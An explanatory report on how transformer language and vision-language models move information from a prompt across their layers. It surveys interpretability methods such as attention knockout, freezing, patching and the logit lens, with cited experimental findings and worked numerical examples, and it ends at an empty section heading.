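# Where language and vision-language models gather context: early-layer information flow and its use in reading and compressing inputs

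## What does it mean for a model to gather context?

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Vision-language models extend the design to pictures and video. To answer a question about a contract or a photograph, such a model has to bring information from the relevant clause or part of the picture to the place where it computes the answer. "Gathering context" is a name for that movement. It happens over a stack of layers inside the network, and a number of experiments suggest that much of it is finished well before the last layer. If so, most of a long input may be unnecessary for the remaining layers, and several methods use this to shorten long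 texts and images.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are usually whole words if the words are common and pieces of words if they are rarer. Each token occupies one position in a sequence, and the model looks up a starting vector for it, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors. The vector for a position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position.

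Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here i is the position, ℓ the layer, a the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so it can only transform what that position already holds. Information moves between positions only through attention, which is why so many experiments on information flow measure or block attention.

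Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information that attention brings to a position in layer 5 is in principle still there in layer 30, unless later layers cancel it. The model computes the probabilities for the first word of the answer from a single vector, the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Anything the model uses from a 300-page report to predict that word has to reach this vector, directly or through other positions.

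### Attention, with three tokens

In every layer, attention derives three vectors from each hidden state by multiplying it with three matrices of learned numbers. These are the query, the key and the value. The match between one position's query and another position's key settles how much the first draws on the second, and the value is what it receives. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

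The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, and M is a mask (explained below). The softmax function raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive shares that add up to 1.

For example, a one-fact document, "Oslo rained", might be followed by the one-word question "where". If each key has four numbers, √d is 2. Say the query of "where" is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the keys of the three words, in order, are (2, 1, 0, 3), (0, 3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 2). Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding up the products gives 4, 0 and 2. Dividing these by √d gives 2, 0 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the attention scores of "where" in this layer. If the values are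 (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), the weighted sum is about (7.1, 1.4), which comes mostly from the value of "Oslo". After this layer, the hidden state at "where" therefore contains some information about Oslo.

A real layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers each. Heads can attend to very different tokens. In *KV Admission*, Huang, Hsiu and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on a long piece of code and found a token that was a main target for a head in layer 22 but received almost no attention from a head in layer 10. The amount of attention a token receives therefore depends on the layer, the head and the position attending to it.

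### The causal mask and the order of a prompt

Models that generate text from left to right apply a causal mask. The entry in M is 0 where a position may draw on another, and minus infinity where the other position comes later. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, later positions get no attention. Suppose the scaled products for "rained" are 1 with "Oslo", 1 with itself and 3 with the later word "where". Without the mask, 79% of the attention from "rained" would go to "where". With the mask, half goes to "Oslo" and half to "rained" itself.

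| Position | draws on "Oslo" | draws on "rained" | draws on "where" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "rained" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "where" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

So when a document or image comes before a question, the question's tokens can use information from it, but its hidden states are the same whatever question follows. The model can select what is relevant to the question only at the question's tokens or later, in the bottom rows of the table.

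Prompt order can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about short passages. The models averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and options first, which is nearly the same as with no passage. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, showed practically no difference between the two orders. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked only the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is lower than with the question and options first, so the drop probably comes partly from the disruption caused by blocking, in addition to the missing information.

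Images follow the same rule, with a complication. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) found that placing a question before an image changes the image's hidden states, moving them toward the things the question mentions. Yet on the NaturalBench test, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 27.0% of question groups entirely right in that order, compared with 35.1% when the image came first, because with the question first, the answering position drew too little on the distant question. The researchers also put the question last and cut every direct link from the answering position to the image, in all 36 layers, and accuracy did not change. Cutting the links to the question instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. This suggests that the question's tokens take up what they need from the image and the answering position collects it from them. The test was coarse, though,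 because the model answered only 58.8% of these yes/no items correctly before any links were cut.

### How an image becomes tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer can classify an image by processing it as a sequence of square patches, much as it would process a sequence of words. Vision-language models build on this. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how this works in LLaVA, the open model family used in much of the research on information flow. The model crops and resizes the picture and divides it into 576 patches. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a vector. A small adapter then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the model joins the resulting image tokens to the text tokens. The language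 model processes both kinds of token in the same way.

The 576 image tokens come from dividing a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. The vision encoder has no causal mask, so information can pass between any two patches before the language model starts. Each image token therefore corresponds to one patch but already carries some information about the rest of the picture.

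Other models use more or fewer tokens. InternVL3.5 merges each block of four neighbouring vectors, leaving 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA that also encodes enlarged sections of the picture, reaches 2,880 in the set-up used in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Commercial models lie in the same range. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives 1,296 tokens for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a maximum of 4,784 for its newer models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024. Google's *Media resolution* page lists 1,120 per image for Gemini 4 by default, and 70 per frame of video. At one frame a second, an hour of video would take 252,000 tokens.

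### Why long inputs are expensive

A model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes all positions in the prompt in parallel. Then it writes one token at a time, and each new token draws on everything before it. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. These keys and values stay valid because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the hidden states of earlier ones.

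Both stages suffer from length, in different ways. In prefill every position forms a product with itself and every earlier one, which makes n(n+1)/2 products for n tokens, in each head of each layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million, and one of 128K (131,072) tokens about 8.6 billion. Twice the length means roughly four times the attention work, although the feed-forward part only doubles. The KV cache grows in proportion to length. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

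2 × layers × key-value heads × key length × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, keys of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, that makes 320 KiB for every token, and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. The model has to go through this store again for each token it writes.

Memory and compute also depend on how many layers process each token. If a model could drop a token after layer 8 of 32, it would store that token's keys and values for 8 layers instead of 32, and the other 24 layers would have one fewer position to process.

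### Transfer, ranking and dispensability

The statement that models gather context early can mean three different things. It can mean that information moves from the input to other positions in early layers (transfer), that an early layer's attention scores are highest for the relevant tokens (ranking), or that after a certain layer, removing the input tokens doesn't change the answer (dispensability).

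Suppose a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer is given a 60,000-token company report, followed by the question "When did the Lyon plant close?" One sentence in the report gives the year.

Suppose a single head in layer 6 of 32 carries the year to the question's last word. Transfer has then happened at layer 6, but the other 31 heads in that layer may draw on neighbouring words or on the first token of the prompt. If we add up the scores of all heads, the Lyon sentence may rank nine-thousandth, and a method that keeps only the thousand highest-scoring tokens would lose it. Or the year may first pass to the full stop at the end of the sentence, and from there to the question. The scores would then correctly point to the full stop, but an excerpt containing only that token would leave out the year.

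A layer's scores can rank the text correctly while later layers still need the tokens. For example, the last position might give its highest scores in layer 13 to the Lyon sentence but receive the digits of the year only in layer 20. Removing the report after layer 13 would then ruin the answer, but the model would answer correctly if rerun from the start on just the top-ranked sentence and the question.

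Dispensability can also hold where ranking is poor. Once the question's tokens hold the year and no later layer needs the report, the scores in those later layers need not favour the Lyon sentence. Dispensability can hold even where no transfer took place. If the closure was famous and the model learned the year in training, one could delete the report before layer 1 without harm. But early transfer does not make the report dispensable if later layers draw on it again, or if the answer runs to several sentences and the model reads another detail from the KV cache for each new word.

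Measurements of the three do give different depths. Zhang and colleagues blocked the question from drawing on the image in LLaVA-1.5-13B, nine neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by about 60% when the block centred on layers 0 to 4 of 40, and again by about 21%, on four of six question types, around layer 10. That is evidence of transfer near the bottom of the stack. For ranking, McDanel, Li and Khaitan (2026), in *CLAA*, compared each layer's order of the prompt tokens in Llama-3.1-8B with the order one gets from the attention that the finished answer pays back to the prompt. Agreement was poor in layers 0 to 4 of 32, and at some deeper layers it dropped sharply. One experiment used images and the other text, so they do not contradict each other, but nobody could have read the second result off the first. (The yardstick in *CLAA* is itself made of attention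 scores, and so cannot settle which tokens the answer needed.)

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) found that models could do without earlier tokens only at even later layers. They replaced the hidden states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors. On questions about capital cities, 32-layer models kept their accuracy only if the replacement fell in about the last 30% of the layers. When Mistral-7B had to find an answer in a paragraph, its accuracy never fully recovered. A milder intervention, freezing the earlier tokens at some layer, did not reduce accuracy on the capital-city questions if the freezing began at about the halfway point or later. But the model can still draw on frozen tokens, so this shows only that they need no further processing, not that the model can do without them.

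"Early" is an imprecise term here. *Discovering the Gems in Early Layers* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2024) picks out the relevant part of a text with layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 of 40 in Mistral Nemo and layer 19 of 32 in Phi 3.5 Mini. The relative depths of these layers (layer number divided by total layers) are about 41%, 48% and 59%, so the last is past the middle. Moving by a single layer can also change the results. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, the method averages 28.0 points with layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and 34.5 with layer 13. From here on, this report gives a layer number and a total whenever it uses "early". Relative depth makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers, but two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth.

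## How can researchers tell at which layer information moves?

Researchers can read every attention score and hidden state in an open model, but these values alone do not show what the model's answer depended on. Most methods therefore change something inside the model while it runs and compare its answers with and without the change. The methods test different claims, so a layer number means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

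### Reading attention maps

An attention map shows the attention scores of one head, or an average over several, as a grid like the three-word table for "Oslo rained where". Researchers can make one by running the unchanged model once.

The score is only one of the factors that decide what moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the output of attention as a sum over heads. Written out for position i in layer ℓ, with j for the head and c for the position it draws on, the sum is:

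a(i, ℓ) = Σⱼ Σ꜀ Aⱼ(i, c) · vⱼ(c) · Oⱼ

Here A is the attention score, v is the value vector, and O is a matrix that projects the head's result back into the hidden state. The attention map shows only A, so it leaves out differences in the size of v. Suppose one position has a score of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a score of 0.2 and a value vector of length 5. Before O is applied, the first contributes 0.06 and the second contributes 1, about 17 times as much, even though its score is a third as large.

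The column labels can mislead too, because a token may hold information from other tokens, as the full stop held information about the year in the earlier Lyon example. Later layers may also cancel or leave unused what a head has brought in. So an attention map can suggest which links to test, but it can't show that the answer depends on them.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues tested links by blocking them. Their method, attention knockout, uses the same device as the causal mask. To stop position r from drawing on position c, they set

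M(r, c) = −∞

in every head of the chosen layers. The score for c becomes 0, and the softmax spreads the attention over the remaining positions. If p1 is the probability of the answer in a normal run and p2 its probability with the links blocked, the effect is the relative change in percent:

100 × (p2 − p1) / p1

In an invented example, a 32-layer model reads a paragraph about a factory, then the question "When did the Lyon plant close?", and gives the right year a probability of 0.80. Only layer 14 carries the year from the paragraph to the question. A researcher who doesn't know this blocks the question's tokens from drawing on the paragraph in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

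| Blocked layers (invented example) | Centre | p2 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 | 0.76 | −5% |
| 6 to 14 | 10 | 0.20 | −75% |
| 10 to 18 | 14 | 0.20 | −75% |
| 14 to 22 | 18 | 0.20 | −75% |
| 15 to 23 | 19 | 0.80 | 0% |

Every window that includes layer 14 gives the same drop, so a graph would show a trough from layer 10 to layer 18, or from 31% to 56% of relative depth, even though layer 14 alone caused it. If layer 8 also carried something the answer needed, its trough would run from layer 4 to layer 12, and the two troughs would overlap and look like one. Zhang and colleagues saw this in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. As they widened the window from 1 layer to 15, two separate drops became deeper and gradually merged.

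Researchers block a link across several layers at once, even though this locates the transfer less precisely, because information blocked in only one layer may already have crossed in an earlier layer or may cross in the next. Geva and colleagues blocked nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, and five of GPT-J's 28. Their prompts were unfinished facts such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked the link from the relation words ("is owned by") in just one layer of GPT-2, the answer's probability barely changed, although wider windows had a clear effect. Several layers probably share that transfer, in which case no single layer number would describe it correctly.

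Intervening on a window of layers can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of intervening on each layer separately. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted a prompt and then restored the original feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, either in several layers at once or one layer at a time. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The experiment did not block attention, but the effects of knocking out attention across a window may well also differ from the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

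The percentage also has limits. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 both count as 75%, though only the first is likely to change the model's answer. If p1 is already 0.95, blocking a link that worked against the right answer can raise the probability by at most about 5%. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in their own tests, where measuring probability failed to reveal an attention head that hurt the answer. They prefer the logit difference, which is the right word's logit minus that of a chosen wrong word. A logit is the raw score a word gets before the softmax turns all scores into probabilities.

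### Spare routes and abnormal states

A link may carry information even if knocking it out causes only a small drop. Suppose the year reaches the last position both directly from the paragraph and through the question's tokens. Cutting one route may leave the answer intact, so researchers would have to cut both to see that the model needs the paragraph.

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an indirect route of this kind when they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe pictures that came with misleading text. When they stopped the generated words from drawing on the image in layers 14 to 16 of 28, the METEOR score, which measures agreement with human captions, stayed at 20.0. It fell to 2.3 when they stopped the instruction's tokens from doing so in the same layers. Testing only the direct link would have suggested that those layers take nothing from the image.

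Models can also compensate for an intervention while they run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers by replacing one attention layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than it normally does, and certain late feed-forward layers, which usually lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if removing a layer directly lowered the answer's logit by 10 points, the net drop would be only 3. The study removed whole layer outputs instead of single links, but nothing suggests that models don't compensate for blocked links too.

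Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake disruption for missing information. In the Oslo example, blocking "where" from drawing on "Oslo" raises its score for "rained" from 0.09 to 0.27 and its score for itself from 0.24 to 0.73. What it receives changes from (7.1, 1.4) to about (1.5, 4.2). The second number triples, although the researcher only meant to remove information. Such a mixture may never have occurred in training, so a wrong answer could come from how later layers process it rather than from the missing information.

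Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that combining parts of natural hidden states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural hidden states each consist of two numbers and all lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured such shifts for three common methods of editing hidden states.

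A shift of this kind can be harmless. For example, if W is the next matrix that processes the hidden state h, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the edit doesn't affect the next step. The shift is harmful when the edit activates a pathway that normal inputs don't activate. The answer may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

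Researchers can easily control for one such disturbance by leaving the first position of the prompt open. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking this position substantially lowers the answer's probability, whichever token is there. When they blocked the subject (the name "Beats Music", for instance), the probability fell by up to 60% if the first position was blocked too, and by up to 40% if it was left open. The drop peaked in much the same layers either way, so in this case the disturbance changed the size of the effect more than the layers where it appeared.

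### Replacing earlier tokens with noise

Researchers can also corrupt the earlier tokens' hidden states instead of cutting the links to them. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced these states with random vectors after some layer k. In a second version, they shuffled the numbers within each hidden state. They kept each vector's length the same in both versions.

If the model still answers correctly, that is strong evidence that the information had already reached the current position, because nothing is left to read elsewhere. A failure is harder to interpret. The softmax spreads attention over all positions, so later layers take in some of the noise, which may be enough to corrupt an answer that was already in place. The test is also very strict, since it destroys the question along with the document. Suppose the year had moved from the paragraph to the question's tokens by layer 12. The model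 would no longer need the paragraph after that, but noise at layer 12 would still ruin the answer if the year had not yet moved from the question's tokens to the last position.

Zhang and Nanda show how much using noise can affect conclusions about depth. They damaged factual prompts in GPT-2 XL either by adding noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Then they restored the original feed-forward outputs, five layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 of 48 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

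To see why, Zhang and Nanda looked at attention heads in the smaller GPT-2 that copy a name to the end of a sentence. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention score of 0.58. Swapping the names preserved this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Adding noise made the heads divide their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information. A peak that appears only under noise is weak evidence for a particular layer, though Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak.

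### Freezing earlier tokens

Freezing is gentler. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz let the earlier tokens pass through the first k layers and then copied their hidden states unchanged to every later layer:

h(i, m) = h(i, k) for all m > k and every earlier position i

The current position still passes through every layer, and each layer computes keys and values from the earlier tokens' frozen hidden states, so the current position can still attend to them. Suppose the digits of the year are present at the paragraph's tokens after layer 10, and the current position collects them in layer 20. Freezing the tokens at layer 10 would not affect the answer, but noise at layer 10 would prevent the model from producing it. Freezing therefore tests only whether the earlier tokens need further processing.

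A failure is again ambiguous, because layer 25 normally receives hidden states processed by 24 layers, and its matrices may work badly on states that stopped changing at layer 10.

### Patching in states from another prompt

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run. In a test on capital cities, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the hidden states at "Italy" after a given layer with those of "France" from another prompt at the same layer. If the model answers "Paris", later layers still take the country from that position. If it answers "Rome", the information they need has already moved to other positions.

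This makes the result easier to interpret than a failure under noise, because either outcome is a sensible answer to some question. But the method needs matched pairs, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could only pair countries whose names have the same number of tokens. The swap also can't reveal where the model keeps information that both prompts share, such as the request for a capital. The patched run isn't entirely natural either, since by layer 15 the representations of the words after "Italy" may already contain something about Italy, while the patched position now represents France.

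Researchers also use patching in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda restored parts of the original run in a damaged one, and their results depended on which words they had damaged. They missed most of the attention heads that copy the answer with one choice of names in a sentence, but found nearly all of them with another.

### Masking the context from a layer onwards

A knockout window closes again after a few layers, and the model may recover what it missed. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) removed this possibility by blocking part of the prompt from layer ℓ to the last layer. They gave models with 30 or 32 layers five sample translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence to translate. To the product of each query and key they added

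m(c) = −∞ if token c belongs to the context, otherwise 0

in layer ℓ and every layer above it, with the samples as the context. This is a direct test of dispensability. If the translations are as good as without the mask, the model needs no access to the samples from layer ℓ on.

Researchers can also locate the last important layer fairly precisely by raising ℓ one layer at a time, because neighbouring runs differ in only one layer. The method gives much less information about earlier transfers. Most of the information from the samples may have moved by layer 5, but if some detail moves in layer 14, masking from layer 10 will still lower performance.

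Sia and colleagues checked whether their models could translate without the samples. With only an instruction, GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored close to 0, so good translations from these two models under the mask could not have come from the instruction alone. Sia and colleagues also masked the whole input, including the sentence to be translated. The models then needed access to the input until much later layers, and some never matched their normal score. So the models stopped needing the samples at a depth where they still needed the sentence.

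### Reading intermediate predictions

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the run unchanged. It treats a hidden state from the middle of the stack as if it came from the last layer. For the last position N after layer ℓ, Zhang and colleagues write it as

P(ℓ) = softmax(E · h(N, ℓ))

where E is the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every word. Plotting the answer's probability over the layers shows from which depth the model's own output step could read the answer at that position.

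Translating a hidden state into word probabilities with the embedding matrix E doesn't show where the answer came from. The answer's probability may rise because attention brought the answer in, or because a feed-forward sublayer computed it from information that had arrived ten layers earlier. A low probability doesn't mean that the information is missing, since a hidden state can hold it in a form that E doesn't translate into the right word. Geva and colleagues warn that the translation is only approximate, especially in early layers, which matter most for claims about early gathering.

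The result also depends on which word researchers track. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang and colleagues found that the answer first became readable in lowercase, around the middle of the 40 layers, and that the capitalised form replaced it in later layers. Tracking only the capitalised form would therefore place the answer's first appearance much too late. In *Instruction Anchor*, the hidden states often decoded into Chinese words, so the researchers added Chinese synonyms to their lists of answers. A later drop in a word's probability does not show that information was lost, because McGrath and colleagues found late feed-forward layers that lower the probability of the leading word.

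| Instrument | Claim it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | A head in this layer draws on these positions | Leaves out the values, and whether the answer depends on the link |
| Attention knockout | The answer depends on direct links between these positions in these layers | Spare routes hide real transfers, and wide windows blur the depth |
| Noise after layer k | The current position needs nothing more from earlier tokens | The noise itself may cause the failure |
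| Freezing at layer k | Earlier tokens need no processing beyond layer k | Later layers can still read the frozen tokens |
| Patching from another prompt | Later layers still take the swapped fact from this position | Blind to whatever the two prompts share |
| Masking from layer ℓ onwards | The model needs no access to the context from layer ℓ on | Reveals little about transfers below layer ℓ |
| Logit lens | The output step could read the answer at this position after layer ℓ | Unreliable in early layers, and does not show the source |

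## At what depth do text models take in what they need?

In 2024, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz proposed that language models process text in two phases. In the lower layers, the current position gathers information from earlier tokens, and in the upper layers it mostly works on what it has gathered. Experiments with other methods have since shown a similar pattern for several kinds of task, usually with the boundary around the middle of the stack. There are many exceptions, including some in the original results.

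### Gathering, then consolidating

The study covered four models with 32 layers each. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B answered 194 questions about capital cities and 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a test in which the answer is a phrase from an accompanying paragraph. They also summarised 100 news articles. All three were very poor at arithmetic, so Llemma-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics, did sums such as "1+2+3=". Besides freezing the earlier tokens or replacing them with noise, the researchers also skipped attention in every layer from some point on. The table shows the layer from which each model could be disturbed without doing worse.

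| Task and model | Earlier tokens frozen | Replaced with noise | Attention skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, all three models | about 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD, Llama2 | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | 25 | never fully | never fully |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 30 | never fully | never fully |
| Summaries, Llama2 | 20 | never | never |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | 16 | about 29 | never |

The results for capital cities fit the two phases best. In the patching test, the models answered "Paris" when "France" replaced "Italy" in the first two thirds of the layers, but still answered "Rome" when the replacement was in the last third. Accuracy usually stayed close to chance up to a certain layer and rose sharply just after it. That layer ranged from 8 of 32 (Llama2, freezing) to 25 of 32 (Yi, shuffled hidden states).

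On SQuAD, Mistral needed the earlier tokens to be processed up to layer 30 of 32 (94%), while Llama2, which has the same number of layers, needed them processed only up to layer 18 to 20. With noise, Mistral and Yi stayed at chance until between layers 15 and 23, then improved sharply but never reached their normal accuracy. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take this as support for two phases. It suggests that the models have gathered much of the information by then, but still need some of what remains in the earlier tokens.

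Noise harmed summaries even more. When the noise came near the top, Llama2 and Mistral scored well below normal, and only Yi matched its normal score. This isn't very surprising, because the name of a capital is only a word or two, while each sentence of a summary needs new details from the article. The noise also destroys the part of the summary that the model has already written.

On arithmetic, Llemma did well when the earlier tokens stopped changing at layer 16, and it even tolerated noise in the top 10% of layers. Oddly, though, skipping attention reduced it to chance no matter which layer the skipping started at. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, which forces the model to use attention through the top layers, but a later study of arithmetic points to a different explanation.

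### Sums that need two layers of attention

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of communication between positions with which a model can still do sums such as "42 + 20 − 15". They restricted Llama-3-8B in three steps. First, they replaced each token's hidden state after layer k with an average:

h̃(i, k) = average of h(i, k) over sums of the same form that have the same token at position i

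If the token is "42", the average is taken over many sums that have "42" in that place and other numbers elsewhere. The result still reflects that the prompt is a sum of three numbers, but not what the other two are. In the next few layers, only the last position could draw on the others. In all remaining layers, each position could draw only on itself and the first token of the prompt.

For sums of three numbers, the restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the cases that the full model got right, with the average in place of layers 0 to 14 and transfer allowed only in layers 15 and 16 of 32 (counting from 0), about 47% to 50% of the way up. In the otherwise intact model, cutting the last position's links in layer 15 alone also caused a large drop on every type of sum. Accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers. Three of the most important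 heads each drew on a different one of the three numbers. The answer was readable with the logit lens only from around layer 24 (75% of the way up), so the last position apparently calculated for several layers after the numbers had arrived.

So this model does not need to attend to the numbers in every layer. But Mamidanna and colleagues always left the link to the first token open, because removing it severely hurt performance. Skipping attention removes this link along with all the others, so Llemma may well have failed because its processing was disrupted, rather than because it lacked information. This explanation is likely but not certain, since the two studies used different models.

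The two-layer route works for a narrow range of prompts. It was perfect on "The sum of A and B is", but reached only 0.5% and 2% of the full model's accuracy on short word problems about cookies, and 0.1% and 2% on one-line Python programs. To solve a word problem, the model has to use the surrounding words to work out who has what and whether to add or subtract, and the averaging probably erases that information. In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the best versions of the route started the transfer after nine layers, needed seven or eight layers for it, and kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers.

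### Facts from training

Geva and colleagues, who introduced attention knockout, tested each of their two models on about 1,200 unfinished facts, keeping only those the model completed correctly. The last position received information from the relation ("is owned by") first, and blocking this information lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Information from the subject ("Beats Music") arrived later, in the middle and upper layers. The order stayed the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

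Information about the subject moves late because the model first has to build it up. To show this, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, the starting vectors averaged 19%, even when using the best token of each subject. At layer 40 of 48, "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Most of this information came from the feed-forward parts of early layers, which add what the model learned in training. Attention heads in later layers then extracted the answer in about 70% of the predictions.

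Answering a question about a document is different. If a report contains the year a plant closed, the model can move that year to the last position without recalling it first. The depth at which facts about Beats Music reach the last position is therefore weak evidence of the depth at which a model could read a document.

The role of the early layers also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared small models and found that recall in GPT-2 and Llama suffered mainly from blocking early feed-forward parts. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model based on it, blocking early attention also reduced recall substantially.

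### Rules from examples

A prompt can also contain examples from which the model has to infer the task. In the translation test of Sia and colleagues, GPT-Neo performed at its normal level when the examples were blocked from about layer 25 of 32 onward (78%), BLOOM from layers 15 to 20 of 30 (50% to 67%), and Llama-7B from layers 13 to 15 of 32 (41% to 47%). Llama's chat version behaved much the same. Both Llama models needed the examples until a later layer when translating into French (about layer 18) than into English (about layer 14), probably because their training data contained much more English.

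When the block began in the lowest layers, the models failed to translate at all, whichever layer it started from. In the middle layers, starting it one layer later could raise the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by more than 20 points. After that, the score levelled off. Leaving a written instruction such as "Translate French to English" unblocked while blocking the examples helped GPT-Neo and BLOOM reach their normal level at an earlier layer, although the instruction alone was useless to them. Apparently the models had taken in part of the task from the examples, and the instruction supplied the rest. Sia and colleagues estimate that dropping five examples at layer 14 of 32 saves 45% of the computation.

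By contrast, GPT-Neo and Llama never got back to their normal scores when the block also covered the sentence to be translated. The model can take in the rule "translate into French" once, because it contains little information and stays the same for the whole answer, but it needs a different part of the sentence for each word it writes. This seems to be the main difference between tasks that fit the two phases and those that don't. Naming a capital, adding three numbers and adopting a rule fit, since the model needs only a little from the context. Summarising and translating a sentence fit badly, and extracting a phrase from a paragraph lies in between, with large differences between models.

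*From Compression to Expression* (2025) also found that models first extract the task from examples, then produce the answer. But a prompt may contain several rules, and models don't necessarily take them all in at the same depth. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed examples of 15 two-step tasks to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so that "fast" became "Slow". When the researchers blocked the models' access to the examples from a fairly early layer on, the models tended to complete only one step and answer "slow", but when the block started later, they answered "Slow".

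Yang and colleagues also tested 69 realistic prompts with several requirements each, blocking access only to the requirements. Qwen2.5-7B started to follow instructions about output format, such as writing in a certain file format, when it could access them up to layers 17 to 20 of 28 (61% to 71%). For instructions about tone or about what to include, the improvement was gradual, with no clear boundary. So if a method drops the prompt at a layer where the model has already taken in the topic, the answer might still be in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues point out that they chose two-step tasks with very different steps, which makes the boundary easier to see than it would be with similar steps.

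### What the first layers do

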